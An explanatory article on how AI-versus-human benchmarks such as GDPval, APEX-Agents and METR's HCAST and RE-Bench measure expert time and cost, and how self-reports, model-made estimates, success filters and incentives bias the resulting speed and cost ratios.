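# How studies measure the time and cost of human experts when comparing them with AI

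## What a human baseline is and how it enters a speed or cost ratio

Studies that compare AI with professional workers usually report a ratio of how many times faster or cheaper the AI was. A prominent example comes from GDPval, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in September 2025. Its tasks cover 44 occupations and include legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the leading models could finish these tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts".

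In the announcement, OpenAI cautioned that it had counted only the time and price of running the models, not the human work of overseeing, correcting and integrating their output. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* repeated both the ratio and the caveat. The caveat concerns the AI's half of the comparison, and neither text explains how the experts' time was determined.

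An appendix to *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 404 minutes and $361 per task for human experts, across 220 of the benchmark's tasks. Experts reported how long their own work took, and reviewers from the same occupation checked the figures. The dollar figures are those times multiplied by the median US wage for the occupation, taken from a government wage table. Relying on these figures doesn't make the hundredfold claim wrong, but if the real average was 200 minutes, the same models were only about fifty times faster.

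Readers can easily lose track of where such a number came from. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare three benchmarks with average human times of 29, 2 and 7 hours. They warn that the 29 hours, for freelance multimedia projects, may be biased because the freelancers reported their own time, and they say GDPval's 7 hours came from having experts complete the tasks. Going by the GDPval paper, the 7 hours are self-reported too.

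### The parts of a baseline

A human baseline is the time, cost and quality of a person's work on a task, used as the standard for judging an AI system. A full baseline includes the hours worked, the hourly price, the quality of the result and a description of who did the work. Headline comparisons give the hours and the price but often omit the quality and the description of the person, even though these two factors can change the result just as much.

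Some cost ratios include quality. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, a study for the company Mercor, Barton (2026) had 12 licensed accountants with about five and a half years' experience each work through four month-end scenarios, finding the right numbers in a company's files and producing a table of results. The accountants scored about 37% on average, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. Barton divided cost by the number of grading criteria met and got $10.35 per criterion for the accountants and $0.21 for Claude, a ratio of 49.

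Much of that gap comes from the quality of the work. If the scores roughly represent the share of criteria met, one attempt by an accountant cost about 18 times as much as one by Claude, and the ratio rises to 49 because the accountants missed most of the criteria. The 18 is the right figure for comparing wages with computing bills, while the 49 is more useful to someone buying correct tables, provided that accountants would also score 37% in their usual jobs. Barton gives reasons to doubt that they would. The participants had no coworkers to ask and no inside knowledge of the company, and the task writers had originally designed the tasks to make AI models fail.

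The hours and the hourly rate in a human baseline should describe the same person. GDPval's experts had 14 years of experience on average, but the study priced their hours at the median wage for their occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this probably understates what such experts cost. The $361 figure therefore combines the hours of experienced workers with the pay of a typical worker, and may not match the cost of any actual person.

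*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which is about how close AI comes to human abilities in general, proposes a different baseline, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. This baseline suits the paper's purpose but is useless for estimating the cost of a legal brief. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people behind it.

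### The naive ratio

With a baseline in hand, the arithmetic is short:

- speed ratio = human hours ÷ AI hours
- cost ratio = (human hours × hourly rate) ÷ AI cost

Patwardhan and colleagues call these naive ratios because they leave out differences in quality and the work needed to use the AI's output. A reviewed ratio, which includes the time to check the output and redo the failures, is far lower on the same tasks.

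Both formulas use human hours, so a baseline that is twice as long as it should be doubles both the speed ratio and the cost ratio, while an error in the hourly rate affects only the cost ratio. A claim of "100x faster and 100x cheaper" is therefore weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because both figures depend on the same estimate of how long the expert took.

Some studies report percentage savings instead of ratios. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 freelancers from Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work, as they did 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. Where both succeeded, the agents took 88.3% less time, a speed ratio of about 8.5. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while two versions of one agent cost $0.94 and $2.39. Those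 costs are 96.2% and 90.4% lower, or ratios of about 26 and 10. Percentage savings close to 100% make large differences in the ratio look small, since a rise from 90% to 96% more than doubles it.

A "naive" comparison also ignores whether the work was done correctly. The cost figures from Wang and colleagues cover all the tasks, including those the agents got wrong, and the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% below the humans'. Part of the apparent saving is therefore the cost of work that someone would still have to do.

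The AI's side of the ratio can also change a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), published less than three months after the hundredfold claim, reports that the new model completed GDPval tasks at more than 11 times the speed of experts and under 1% of their cost. Its deliverables beat or tied the experts' in 70.9% of comparisons, against 38.8% for the earlier GPT-5. If the expert average was still 404 minutes, the model's time per task rose from about 4 minutes at a ratio of 100 to about 37 minutes at a ratio of 11. The speed ratio fell by a factor of about nine while the work got better, so a falling ratio need not mean that AI has become less capable.

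### One report, three baselines

In an invented example, an analyst writes a ten-page market report, and an AI agent produces a comparable one in 10 minutes for $5. The calculated speed-up can depend heavily on the source of the figure for the analyst's time.

A month later, the analyst recalls that the report took a day, which we count as 8 hours. A researcher then gives the same brief to a similar analyst in a timed session, where someone records the working time. The researcher stops the clock for lunch and phone calls and gets 5 hours. A contractor offers to write the report for $600 and deliver it in three days. In this example, an analyst's time costs $50 an hour.

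| Source of the human figure | Human time | Human cost | Speed ratio | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered duration | 8 hours | $400 | 48 | 80 |
| Timed session | 5 hours | $250 | 30 | 50 |
| Contractor's quote | 3 days to delivery | $600 | 432 | 120 |

The AI is the same in every row. The analyst, working from memory, probably rounded up to a working day and included some time spent on email. The contractor's price has to cover calls with the client, a round of revisions, unpaid hours spent finding the next job and some profit. The quote doesn't give hours worked, so the speed ratio in the last row uses the delivery date, which is why it looks so odd. Inferring 12 hours of work by dividing $600 by $50, for a speed ratio of 72, would mean assuming that the whole price is labour at $50 an hour, which the quote doesn't show.

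The right row depends on what the firm would do without the AI. A firm that would otherwise hire the contractor saves close to $600, before subtracting the cost of any checking. A firm that already employs the analyst frees 5 hours of the analyst's time, and whether that time is worth $250 depends on what the analyst does with it.

### Active and elapsed time

Active time is the time someone spends working on a task, excluding breaks and waiting. Elapsed time runs from receiving the task to delivering the result, including waiting. The same report might take 5 hours of active time and three days of elapsed time. Labour cost roughly follows active time, while a client with a deadline cares about elapsed time. Comparing a person's elapsed time with the AI's running time is misleading because the ratio counts hours the person spent sleeping or working for other clients towards the AI's speed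 advantage.

The distinction between the two is not always clear in practice. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate published AI research, gave its human participants a four-week window in which they worked part-time and logged their active hours on a timesheet. The total also included hours when a participant's computer ran experiments unattended, such as overnight, so it combined active time with one kind of waiting. This choice is defensible, since the experiments are part of the job and an agent has to wait for them too, but it affects how the result should be read. OpenAI's o1 model led at first, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours counted this way, which could be considerably longer in calendar time for someone working part-time.

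### Why no task has one true duration

Suppose a study had perfect clocks and counted only active time. It still wouldn't find *the* time that a task takes.

In a side experiment for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared how long different people needed to fix a small set of real issues from the code of METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The contractors lacked context, meaning knowledge of the project that is not in the task instructions, and were not necessarily worse programmers. At the top of that range, an AI agent that is 18 times as fast as a contractor is only as fast as a maintainer.

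METR's published task times are deliberately at the slow end of the range for human experts. For most of its tasks, METR hires skilled professionals, generally gives them the same instructions as the AI and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project. This advice is sound, but readers will miss it if they see only "two hours of expert work".

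Duration also depends on when the person decides the work is good enough. Two-thirds of the freelancers who built a landing page for Wang and colleagues made it adapt to phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all the agents produced only laptop versions. The freelancers' extra work lengthens the baseline and makes the agents look faster, although a client might have been willing to pay for it. An instruction to hurry, like METR's, has the opposite effect.

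The best a study can do is publish the conditions of its human baseline along with the number. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires studies to report at least how much time the baseline participants had and what resources they could use. It also discusses participants' incentives and the time they spent on a typical question. A speed ratio must use the time spent, which is easy to confuse with the time allowed.

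### What the ratios are for

People use these baselines to judge savings, to forecast automation and to express AI ability in human hours, and a baseline that suits one purpose can mislead in another. Judging savings requires a baseline from the person who would otherwise do the job, with that person's context and real price, plus a record of the time people spend instructing the AI and checking its output. In a note on the limits of its own method, METR (2026) says that estimating such a speed-up takes much richer data than its task times, such as screen recordings. Forecasting mostly requires consistency. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task that AI completes half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If every human time were twice too long, the trend would keep its slope and a forecast date would move by one doubling, or seven months. Even a tenfold error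 would move it by only about two years. An error that grows with task length is more worrying because it distorts the trend itself, and METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have estimated times rather than timed baselines. Expressing ability in human hours requires a clearly described reference person who works from the same instructions as the AI. METR's "time horizon", the task length at which an AI has a given chance of success, is a measure of this kind. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a low-context professional two hours, however long the AI takes.

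## Durations that experts or AI models estimate

The easiest way to learn how long a task takes is to ask someone who does that work for a living. This gives a self-reported duration, which is the time an expert says a task took or would take, without a clock record to confirm it. OpenAI's hundredfold claim for GDPval relies on self-reported durations. Some newer studies instead have an AI model estimate how long a human would need.

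The mistakes people make when estimating a duration depend on whether the researcher asks them to recall how long a job took last year, forecast how long one will take next week, or judge how long a colleague would need.

### How GDPval got its times

GDPval's times began as reports from the experts who wrote its tasks, each of whom stated when submitting a task how long it takes in real work. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with at least four years in their occupation and had them base the tasks on work from their own careers. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished deliverable such as a report or a spreadsheet.

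Reviewers then checked every task at least three times, and five times on average. A generalist checked it against the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation judged whether it was typical of the job and whether a colleague could complete it from the materials supplied. A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task met the standard. Several people from the occupation also independently checked the stated time and corrected it if they thought it was wrong.

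This procedure should catch blunders, such as a writer entering 80 hours instead of 8. It is much less likely to catch a mistake that a whole profession shares, since most reviewers came from the same pool of experts as the writers. The reviewers could see the request, the files and the deliverable, but they had no record of the original work, so a corrected time is still an estimate. If accountants generally believe that a certain reconciliation takes a day when it takes five hours, the reviewers are unlikely to correct that estimate. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the times could be too high or too low.

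The screening of tasks may also have raised the time estimates slightly. An automated check flagged tasks that looked too simple, such as those that seemed to take five minutes. That makes sense for a benchmark of substantial work, but writers who know that short tasks get questioned have a mild reason to round up their estimates.

A harder problem is that the expert and the AI may not have had the same job. The experts reported the time for real work, while the AI received a tidied version of it. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the prompts supply the full context of a task, whereas in real life it often takes effort to work out what the task is. For example, a lawyer might remember spending six hours on a memo, including one hour finding out what the client wanted, which the prompt already explains to the AI. The lawyer could report six hours or five, depending on how they understood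 the question about how long the work took, and another lawyer could easily understand it differently.

Monitoring software in the study recorded that experts took 109 minutes on average to assess an AI's deliverable. The study's reviewed ratio therefore compares a remembered time for doing the work with a logged time for checking it. If the remembered times are too long, the comparison favours the AI.

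### Two averages for the same 220 tasks

The durations vary enormously. Patwardhan and colleagues give these figures, in hours, for the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public and for the full set:

| | 220 public tasks | All 1,320 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Lower quartile | 2.38 | 2 |
| Median | 5 | 4 |
| Upper quartile | 10 | 8 |
| Longest | 100 | 605 |
| Mean | 9.49 | 8.63 |

The quartiles of the full set are 2, 4 and 8 hours, or a quarter, a half and the whole of a standard working day. Many of the experts probably answered in fractions of a day, so their estimates give a rough idea of the work involved, but a difference between 7 and 8 hours tells us little.

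The mean of the public tasks is almost twice the median because a few tasks are very long. One 100-hour task adds 27 minutes to the mean. If its writer had estimated 60 hours instead, the mean would drop by 11 minutes, and a reviewer probably couldn't tell from the finished product which estimate was right. The average used in a speed ratio therefore depends heavily on the longest tasks, whose durations are the hardest to remember.

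The mean of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) in this table is also 41% higher than the 404 minutes that the same paper uses in its speed analysis. The paper describes the 220 tasks as the same in both.

The gap between the two means, 9.49 hours and 404 minutes, might not be an error. In the October 2025 version, experts in the occupation rated each task on several points, including the time to complete it, and the researchers based the task's dollar value on "the average estimated completion time". The 9.49 hours could then be an average of several people's estimates, and the 404 minutes an average of the task writers' own corrected reports. The later conference version instead bases the dollar values on the time reported by the expert who wrote the task, which rules out this explanation at least for the dollar values. It still prints both means and does not explain the gap.

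The two averages differ less in cost than in time. The average task costs $398 in the table and $361 in the speed analysis, only 9% less. The table's average is 2.76 hours longer but only $37 higher, so the extra time costs about $14 an hour, compared with about $54 an hour for the speed analysis's 404 minutes. If the speed analysis had simply used shorter times across the board, the cost would have fallen by the same percentage as the hours. The two averages probably come from differently corrected sets of times, but that is a guess.

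GPT-5's naive speed ratio is 90 in the paper but would be 127 with the longer mean.

### Fresh experts and a clock

The obvious way to check an estimated duration is to time someone else doing the task. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) did this in *APEX-Agents* for part of a benchmark of 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals first acted out client projects for five to ten days, producing a large, realistic set of emails, slides and spreadsheets. Experts then wrote tasks that an AI agent could solve from those files. One task asks for a company's price-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from its annual accounts. The experts also estimated how long an industry professional would need for each task in the real world.

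Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks completed 96 of them from scratch. The estimates for these 96 averaged 1.70 hours, 24% more than the actual average of 1.37 hours.

The paper gives the overestimate as 0.45 hours, or 33%, but this appears to be a mistake. That figure is the difference between the average estimate for all 480 tasks (1.82 hours) and the average actual time for only 96 of them (1.37 hours). On those 96 tasks, the estimates exceed the actual times by an average of 0.33 hours.

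An average overestimate of about 20 minutes is modest, which is reassuring for anyone who needs only a rough average. But comparing two averages doesn't show how accurate the individual estimates were. Every estimate might have been 24% too high, or half of them might have been double the real time and many of the others far too low. Which of these happened matters to anyone who wants to know how long a particular task takes, or whether AI does better on short tasks than on long ones.

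Some of the 24% may come from differences in working conditions rather than misjudgement. The estimates were for work in the real world, while the people who did the tasks had every necessary file in one place, which would make the estimates look too high. Those people were also new to each project, which would make the estimates look too low, because an associate who had been on it for a week would have known where to look.

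Doing the tasks also revealed minor problems with the prompt, the grading criteria or the accompanying data in 10% of them, even though the tasks had already been through multiple rounds of review. Careful readers evidently miss problems that become clear when someone does the work, and GDPval's reviewers checked its durations mainly by careful reading.

Dividing GDPval's 404 minutes by 1.24 would give 326, but the correction may not be valid there because GDPval's tasks are several times longer on average. Psychologists have found that whether people overestimate or underestimate a task's duration can depend on its length.

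### When people guess too low and when too high

The best-known error in this field is the planning fallacy, the tendency to forecast that a task will go smoothly even when one knows that similar tasks have usually run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked university students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. They had imagined how the work would proceed and paid little attention to how earlier projects had gone. People in these experiments underestimated their own completion times but not other people's.

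The thesis experiment provides little evidence that experts' estimates are too low, or that AI's advantage is therefore even larger than reported. A labour-cost baseline needs active time, but the students predicted a date, so their error was in elapsed time. A student with 40 hours of writing left can estimate those hours correctly and still finish three weeks late because of other activities.

Research on software projects is a closer comparison, because it often counts hours of work. Moløkken and Jørgensen (2003), in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that most projects overran their estimates, typically by 30–40%. Bad judgement is not the only cause. Clients add requirements along the way, and a company that wants a contract has reason to make a low estimate. Neither applies to an expert describing a finished job to a researcher.

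That expert relies on memory. In *Underestimating the Duration of Future Events*, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) reviewed evidence that people remember past tasks as shorter than they were. They think forecasts are too low partly because people base them on these memories. If this holds for professional work, the times reported in GDPval are too short.

The APEX-Agents estimates were too long, however, possibly because of the tasks' length. *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012), a review of research on time prediction, reports that people commonly overestimate how long short tasks take and underestimate long ones. This is partly because someone who is unsure how long a task takes tends to guess closer to a typical length, which raises estimates for short tasks and lowers them for long ones. Short tasks also leave more room for overestimates, since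 a guess for a ten-minute task can be at most ten minutes too low but can easily be 50 minutes too high.

The APEX-Agents tasks, at one to two hours, would count as short in this sense. GDPval's tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours, so its estimates could be too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. Because the long tasks dominate the mean, the average could be too low while most of the individual times are too high.

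Reviewers may not correct these errors, because people's estimates stay close to a number they have already seen. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, Aranda and Easterbrook (2005) asked participants to estimate how long the same software project would take, but varied a client's casual guess in the project description. Participants who read the high guess gave much higher estimates than those who read the low one. Similarly, a GDPval reviewer who accepts an estimate of 8 hours might also have accepted 6.

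### Beliefs about AI's help, set against measured times

A 2025 experiment by METR, the research organisation behind the time-horizon measure, shows how wrong estimates of time can be. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% before they started, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. In its report on a later survey about AI use, METR (2026) describes the error as an average overestimate of 40 percentage points.

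The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their code unusually well. The gap between what the developers believed and the measured times matters more here. Even the measured times were partly self-reports, since the developers noted how long each task had taken. But they did this right after finishing each task, and they had recorded their screens. They were much further off when they had to estimate how a whole series of tasks would have gone under different conditions.

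Suppose that a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, which matches the trial's average slowdown. A developer who believes that AI saved 20% could know the 100 minutes but think the work with AI took only 80. Or the developer could know the 119 minutes but think the same work without AI would have taken 149, a human baseline that is 49% too long. The 40-point gap alone doesn't show how much each mistake contributed.

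GDPval's experts described ordinary work without comparing it to anything, so the trial is not evidence that their times are 40% off. It is better evidence against asking people who already use AI how long a task would have taken them without it. METR adds that surveys have generally produced larger estimates of AI's effect on productivity than field experiments, though it finds it hard to determine how large the exaggeration is.

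### A physicist's day

Some studies describe the human time only in rough terms. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) is a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with checkable answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them, for under $3 each on average. According to the abstract, a world expert working without AI could solve a typical problem in "about a day or less", and experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer.

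This seems to be the judgement of people who know the field rather than the result of timed attempts. Specialists contributed the problems, and a group of moderators adjusted them and ran the tests. A contributor who has just done a calculation can judge well whether it takes an afternoon or a month. Readers can tell from the phrase that these are serious but bounded calculations.

An estimate of "a day or less" is a poor input for a ratio, though, because it is an upper limit and applies to a typical problem. If an agent took 30 minutes, it would be at most 16 times as fast as the expert based on an eight-hour day, but only 4 times as fast on a problem that the expert could solve in two hours. It is also unclear whether a day means eight hours of work or the time from one morning to the next. The choice of expert widens the range further, because few research groups have access to the world's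 leading expert on every problem, and the realistic alternative is often a specialist in a neighbouring field.

The model also found errors in some of the human solutions, so several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right. A duration based on the time spent on a faulty solution is too short, because a correct one would have required at least some further checking.

### Asking an AI model for the human time

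Consulting experts about every conversation people have with a chatbot would be too slow and expensive. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory instead had the company's Claude model estimate how long each task in 100,000 real conversations would take with and without AI. Claude's estimates averaged about 90 minutes per task without AI, with a typical time saving of about 80%.

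METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, explains how Tamkin and McCrory use these estimates to calculate a productivity gain for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory match the conversations to occupational tasks and find that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages. They combine that share with the 80% saving and get a productivity gain of roughly 17%. An error in the model's estimates of how long people take therefore carries over into the figure for the whole economy.

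Anthropic compared the model's estimates with tracked times on a set of software tasks that also had human estimates, a check that many expert estimates never get, and describes the model's accuracy as promising. But the test covered only software engineering, where written records of tasks and their durations are plentiful, while the conversations included many other kinds of work. Anthropic also notes that the model doesn't know the user's expertise, working habits or constraints. A request to fix a contract clause looks the same in a transcript whether it comes from a lawyer who would need five minutes or a shop owner who would need a weekend.

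*Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes how Cognition, which sells an AI software engineer called Devin, tried to estimate how many hours of engineering work each Devin session is worth. The company calls language models "notoriously bad at time estimates" and says it reached a correlation of 0.74, on a logarithmic scale, only after careful tuning. Cognition has an obvious interest in high estimates, so its admission that models estimate time poorly is more credible than the correlation it reports.

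A correlation of 0.74 means that the system is fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, but its estimates of the hours can still be wrong. If three tasks need 1, 4 and 16 hours and a model estimates 3, 12 and 48, the correlation on a logarithmic scale is a perfect 1, even though every estimate is three times the actual time. Anyone validating such a system for use in speed or cost ratios therefore needs to report the average error as well as the correlation.

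In an exploratory analysis of sessions with coding agents, METR (2026) uses Anthropic's definition of time savings, which divides the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with it. A bias that inflates or deflates both estimates by the same factor cancels out. The biases are unlikely to match, however, because transcripts contain direct evidence of what happened with AI, whereas nobody did the work without it.

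People sometimes use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Making a chart with AI saves an analyst no time if the analyst would never have made it otherwise, even if it would have taken three hours by hand. METR's note on task substitution gives an invented example in which three ways of measuring AI's benefit produce gains of 67%, 124% and 200%. Even a perfect estimate of the human time would not determine which measure to use.

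### Simulated workers in EconEvals

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) have a language model play the role of the worker. Their project, EconEvals, aims to cover all 18,796 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Timing people on that many tasks would be impractical.

For each task, the model generates a job title, an employer and some years of experience. It then answers an interviewer's questions in that role, breaks the task into steps and estimates how many minutes each one takes. Next it receives a sample of chatbot output for the task and estimates the minutes saved at each step. A further check removes steps that don't belong to the task. The researchers run the whole simulation three times and keep the median saving.

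One published example is a computer programmer who has to design software. The simulated programmer lists eight steps, such as 30 minutes to clarify the requirements with a product manager and 60 minutes to draw a diagram of the workflow. The steps total 290 minutes before the irrelevant ones are removed, and a chatbot would save 115 of those minutes, or 40%. All eight original times are multiples of five minutes, much like a person's answers would be.

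This method lets readers see where the total comes from and dispute it. A programmer might object that a conversation with a product manager takes 90 minutes in practice. If the chatbot still saved only 10 minutes of it, the total saving would fall from 40% to 33%. EconEvals reports savings as percentages, so its results depend more on the relative lengths of the steps than on the total. If every step really takes twice as long and the chatbot saves twice as many minutes, the percentage stays the same. But if someone divided the 290 minutes by an AI's running time, the resulting ratio would be half what it should be.

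Wan and colleagues compare their results with records of how people use Claude. The simulation predicts a time saving of at least a quarter for 73% of the tasks with noticeable use. This is some evidence that the method identifies tasks where AI is useful, but people can use a tool often without saving as much time as predicted. Comparing the estimated durations with recorded times would test them more directly.

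### What experts changed in AlphaEval

A compromise is to let a model make the first estimate and have an expert correct it. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, took this approach for 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their business. A language model read each task, listed the professions it would require and estimated the hours for each. Practitioners then reviewed the estimates, and the ratio of their hours to the model's gives a correction factor:

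| Type of work | What the expert did | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement and operations | Set an hourly rate that implied fewer hours | 0.33 |
| Software engineering | Reassessed each task, allowing for reusable code | 0.38 |
| Finance, one group of tasks | Halved all the hours | 0.50 |
| Human resources | Applied a rate of 20 résumés an hour | 0.64 |
| Technology research | Cut all the hours by 20% | 0.80 |
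| Finance, a second group | Accepted the estimates | 1.00 |
| Finance, a third group | Raised two complex tasks by half | 1.04 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | Regrouped ten tasks into three modules | 1.54 |

The same model's estimates were apparently three times too high for procurement and a third too low for clinical work, so no single correction would have fixed them. Lu and colleagues conclude that models overestimate how long routine tasks take and underestimate specialised ones, and that neither a model nor an expert would be enough alone.

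The factors don't all measure the same thing, though. The recruiter's rate of 20 résumés an hour is a claim about speed that could be tested by timing recruiters. The procurement expert gave a price per hour, which by itself doesn't determine how many hours a task takes. The software expert accounted for a developer's ability to reuse code from one app in the next, which cut the total from 2,458 hours to 946. A company may well work this way, but the model had estimated how long each app would take on its own. The AI agents in the benchmark also build each app separately, in an isolated environment. A fair comparison would allow code reuse for both the developer and the agents, or for neither.

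The paper's totals are also inconsistent. According to the paper, the corrections reduced the whole benchmark from 3,240 hours to 2,420, a cut of 820, but the software correction alone removed 1,512 hours. Both figures can be right only if corrections in other fields added almost 700 hours, and the increases listed for healthcare and finance total fewer than 100. The corrected total of 2,420 matches the sum of the six fields, so the error is probably in the uncorrected total. If so, the model overestimated the hours by considerably more than the paper's summary suggests.

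The main problem is that the factors measure only how far an expert disagreed with a model, since nobody timed the work to see which was closer. The experts saw the model's number first, which may have kept their estimates near it, as the client's guess did in the software experiment. Halving the estimated hours for every task in a group is also a very rough correction. Timing a few practitioners on a handful of the tasks, as in APEX-Agents, would have shown whether a factor such as 0.50 was about right.

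## Timed sessions and how attempts become one number

Timing experts while they work avoids relying on their memory of how long a task took. But several people usually attempt the same task, some fail, and one successful attempt can take several times as long as another. Researchers need a rule for turning these attempts into one duration, and their choice of rule can change the result as much as a faulty memory would.

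### How METR times an HCAST task

Most of METR's longer tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of these tasks in their study of time horizons. They take a person between about a minute and 30 hours. In one that takes just under an hour, the participant writes a program that converts data from one format to another, and has to infer the conversion rules from example files.

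METR hires people who work in the task's field. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Participants work in the same computer environment as the AI agents and generally get the same instructions and tools, although HCAST participants may not use AI.

Software records the participant's screen and audio, and reviewers check the recordings for cheating. Participants earn bonuses for completing the task and for being faster than others who attempt it. A program scores the finished work between 0 and 1, though many tasks allow only 0 or 1. For the other tasks, METR sets a target score for participants to reach. Attempts that reach the target count as successes unless the reviewers find a problem, such as forbidden AI use.

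Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. The attempts they discarded include invalid ones and, apparently, some on HCAST tasks outside the 97, so the resulting 62% is not a success rate. Elsewhere in the paper, they report the same 286 successes out of 558 attempts, this time also counting a second set of tasks, RE-Bench.

For 21 of the 97 tasks, no timed attempt succeeded, so the researchers estimated the duration from how long similar tasks had taken and from test runs in which someone had completed the task under looser conditions. The other 76 tasks have an average of just under four successful timed attempts each. Most of the 21 are among the longer tasks. One likely reason is that METR paid participants for up to eight hours per task, which is not enough for a 30-hour job.

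Estimated and measured times in the same dataset may not be comparable. Kwa and colleagues saw this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems for which engineers had estimated the repair times. METR's contractors took much longer than the estimates on the easiest problems, while the gap was smaller on harder ones. The engineers had assumed someone who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, which the contractors had not. If METR's own estimates err in a similar way, the times for its long tasks could be systematically too short or too long compared with the measured ones. METR marks time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

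Kwa and colleagues added 66 tasks that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. METR's usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement, which doesn't matter for an hour's work but would badly distort the time for a two-second task. METR staff therefore did these tasks in a web app built for them, which started timing after the general instructions and stopped when the person answered. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, so it hardly matters how the study treats failures on these tasks.

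Timing human attempts is expensive. The study used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours of work, and still had only a handful of successes for each HCAST task.

### Fixing the time and measuring the score

RE-Bench has seven machine learning research tasks, such as speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip or turning the small GPT-2 model into a good chatbot. These tasks have no natural end, because the code can always be a little faster. METR recruited participants from the same pool as for HCAST, but gave them eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. It then set every task's duration at eight hours. An AI agent succeeds if it matches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

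The researchers chose the eight-hour limit and measured how far people got in that time, which makes a speed ratio hard to interpret. If an agent reaches the experts' average eight-hour score in one hour, it looks eight times as fast as they are. But an expert who passed that score after five hours would have kept working for another three, and the agent was only five times as fast as that person. For participants who hadn't reached the average after eight hours, a ratio of eight is too low.

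An "eight-hour task" means different things in HCAST and RE-Bench. In HCAST, it is a task that successful participants typically finish in eight hours. In RE-Bench, it is a task on which the agent has to match the average score of all participants after eight hours, including those who did badly. RE-Bench participants could also use AI tools, so that average may be higher than people would reach unaided.

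### What happens to the failures

HCAST uses a success filter, which counts only successful human attempts towards the baseline time. Kwa and colleagues used it partly because they could not afford enough attempts to estimate how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent. They also thought they could learn little about the task from many of the failures. Some participants lacked the necessary expertise, and others stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps interruption or boredom. An AI agent doesn't get bored in the same way, so a baseline that included these failures would partly measure human working habits.

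Dropping failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, as METR acknowledges, and makes the AI's speed advantage look smaller. For example, ten people might attempt a task. Five finish in about three hours, and the other five, who would have needed ten hours, give up after four. The baseline is then about three hours. Kwa and colleagues expect the effect to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

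METR's times aren't necessarily too short overall, because the participants' lack of context makes them longer. The sizes of the two errors are uncertain, so they may not cancel out.

METR's payment scheme made the problem with failures worse. Suppose a contractor is two hours into a task and expects to need six more, with a 50% chance of earning a $300 bonus. Continuing is worth $25 an hour in expected bonuses. The next task might take one hour and offer a 90% chance of $60, or $54 an hour, so the contractor does better to give up or submit a quick guess and move on. The attempt is then recorded as a failure after two hours, even though the contractor might well have finished after eight. These amounts are invented, but Kwa and colleagues describe the same incentive in their own scheme.

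Bonuses for speed also affect which successful attempts remain in the data. A contractor who sees only a slow solution has a reason to quit, so the completed attempts come disproportionately from people who found the task easy.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human participants, treating them as if they were an AI model. Their formula for the probability of success is

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

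where *t* is the task's duration according to the baseline, *h* is the time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and converts zero into 50%. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is therefore one half.

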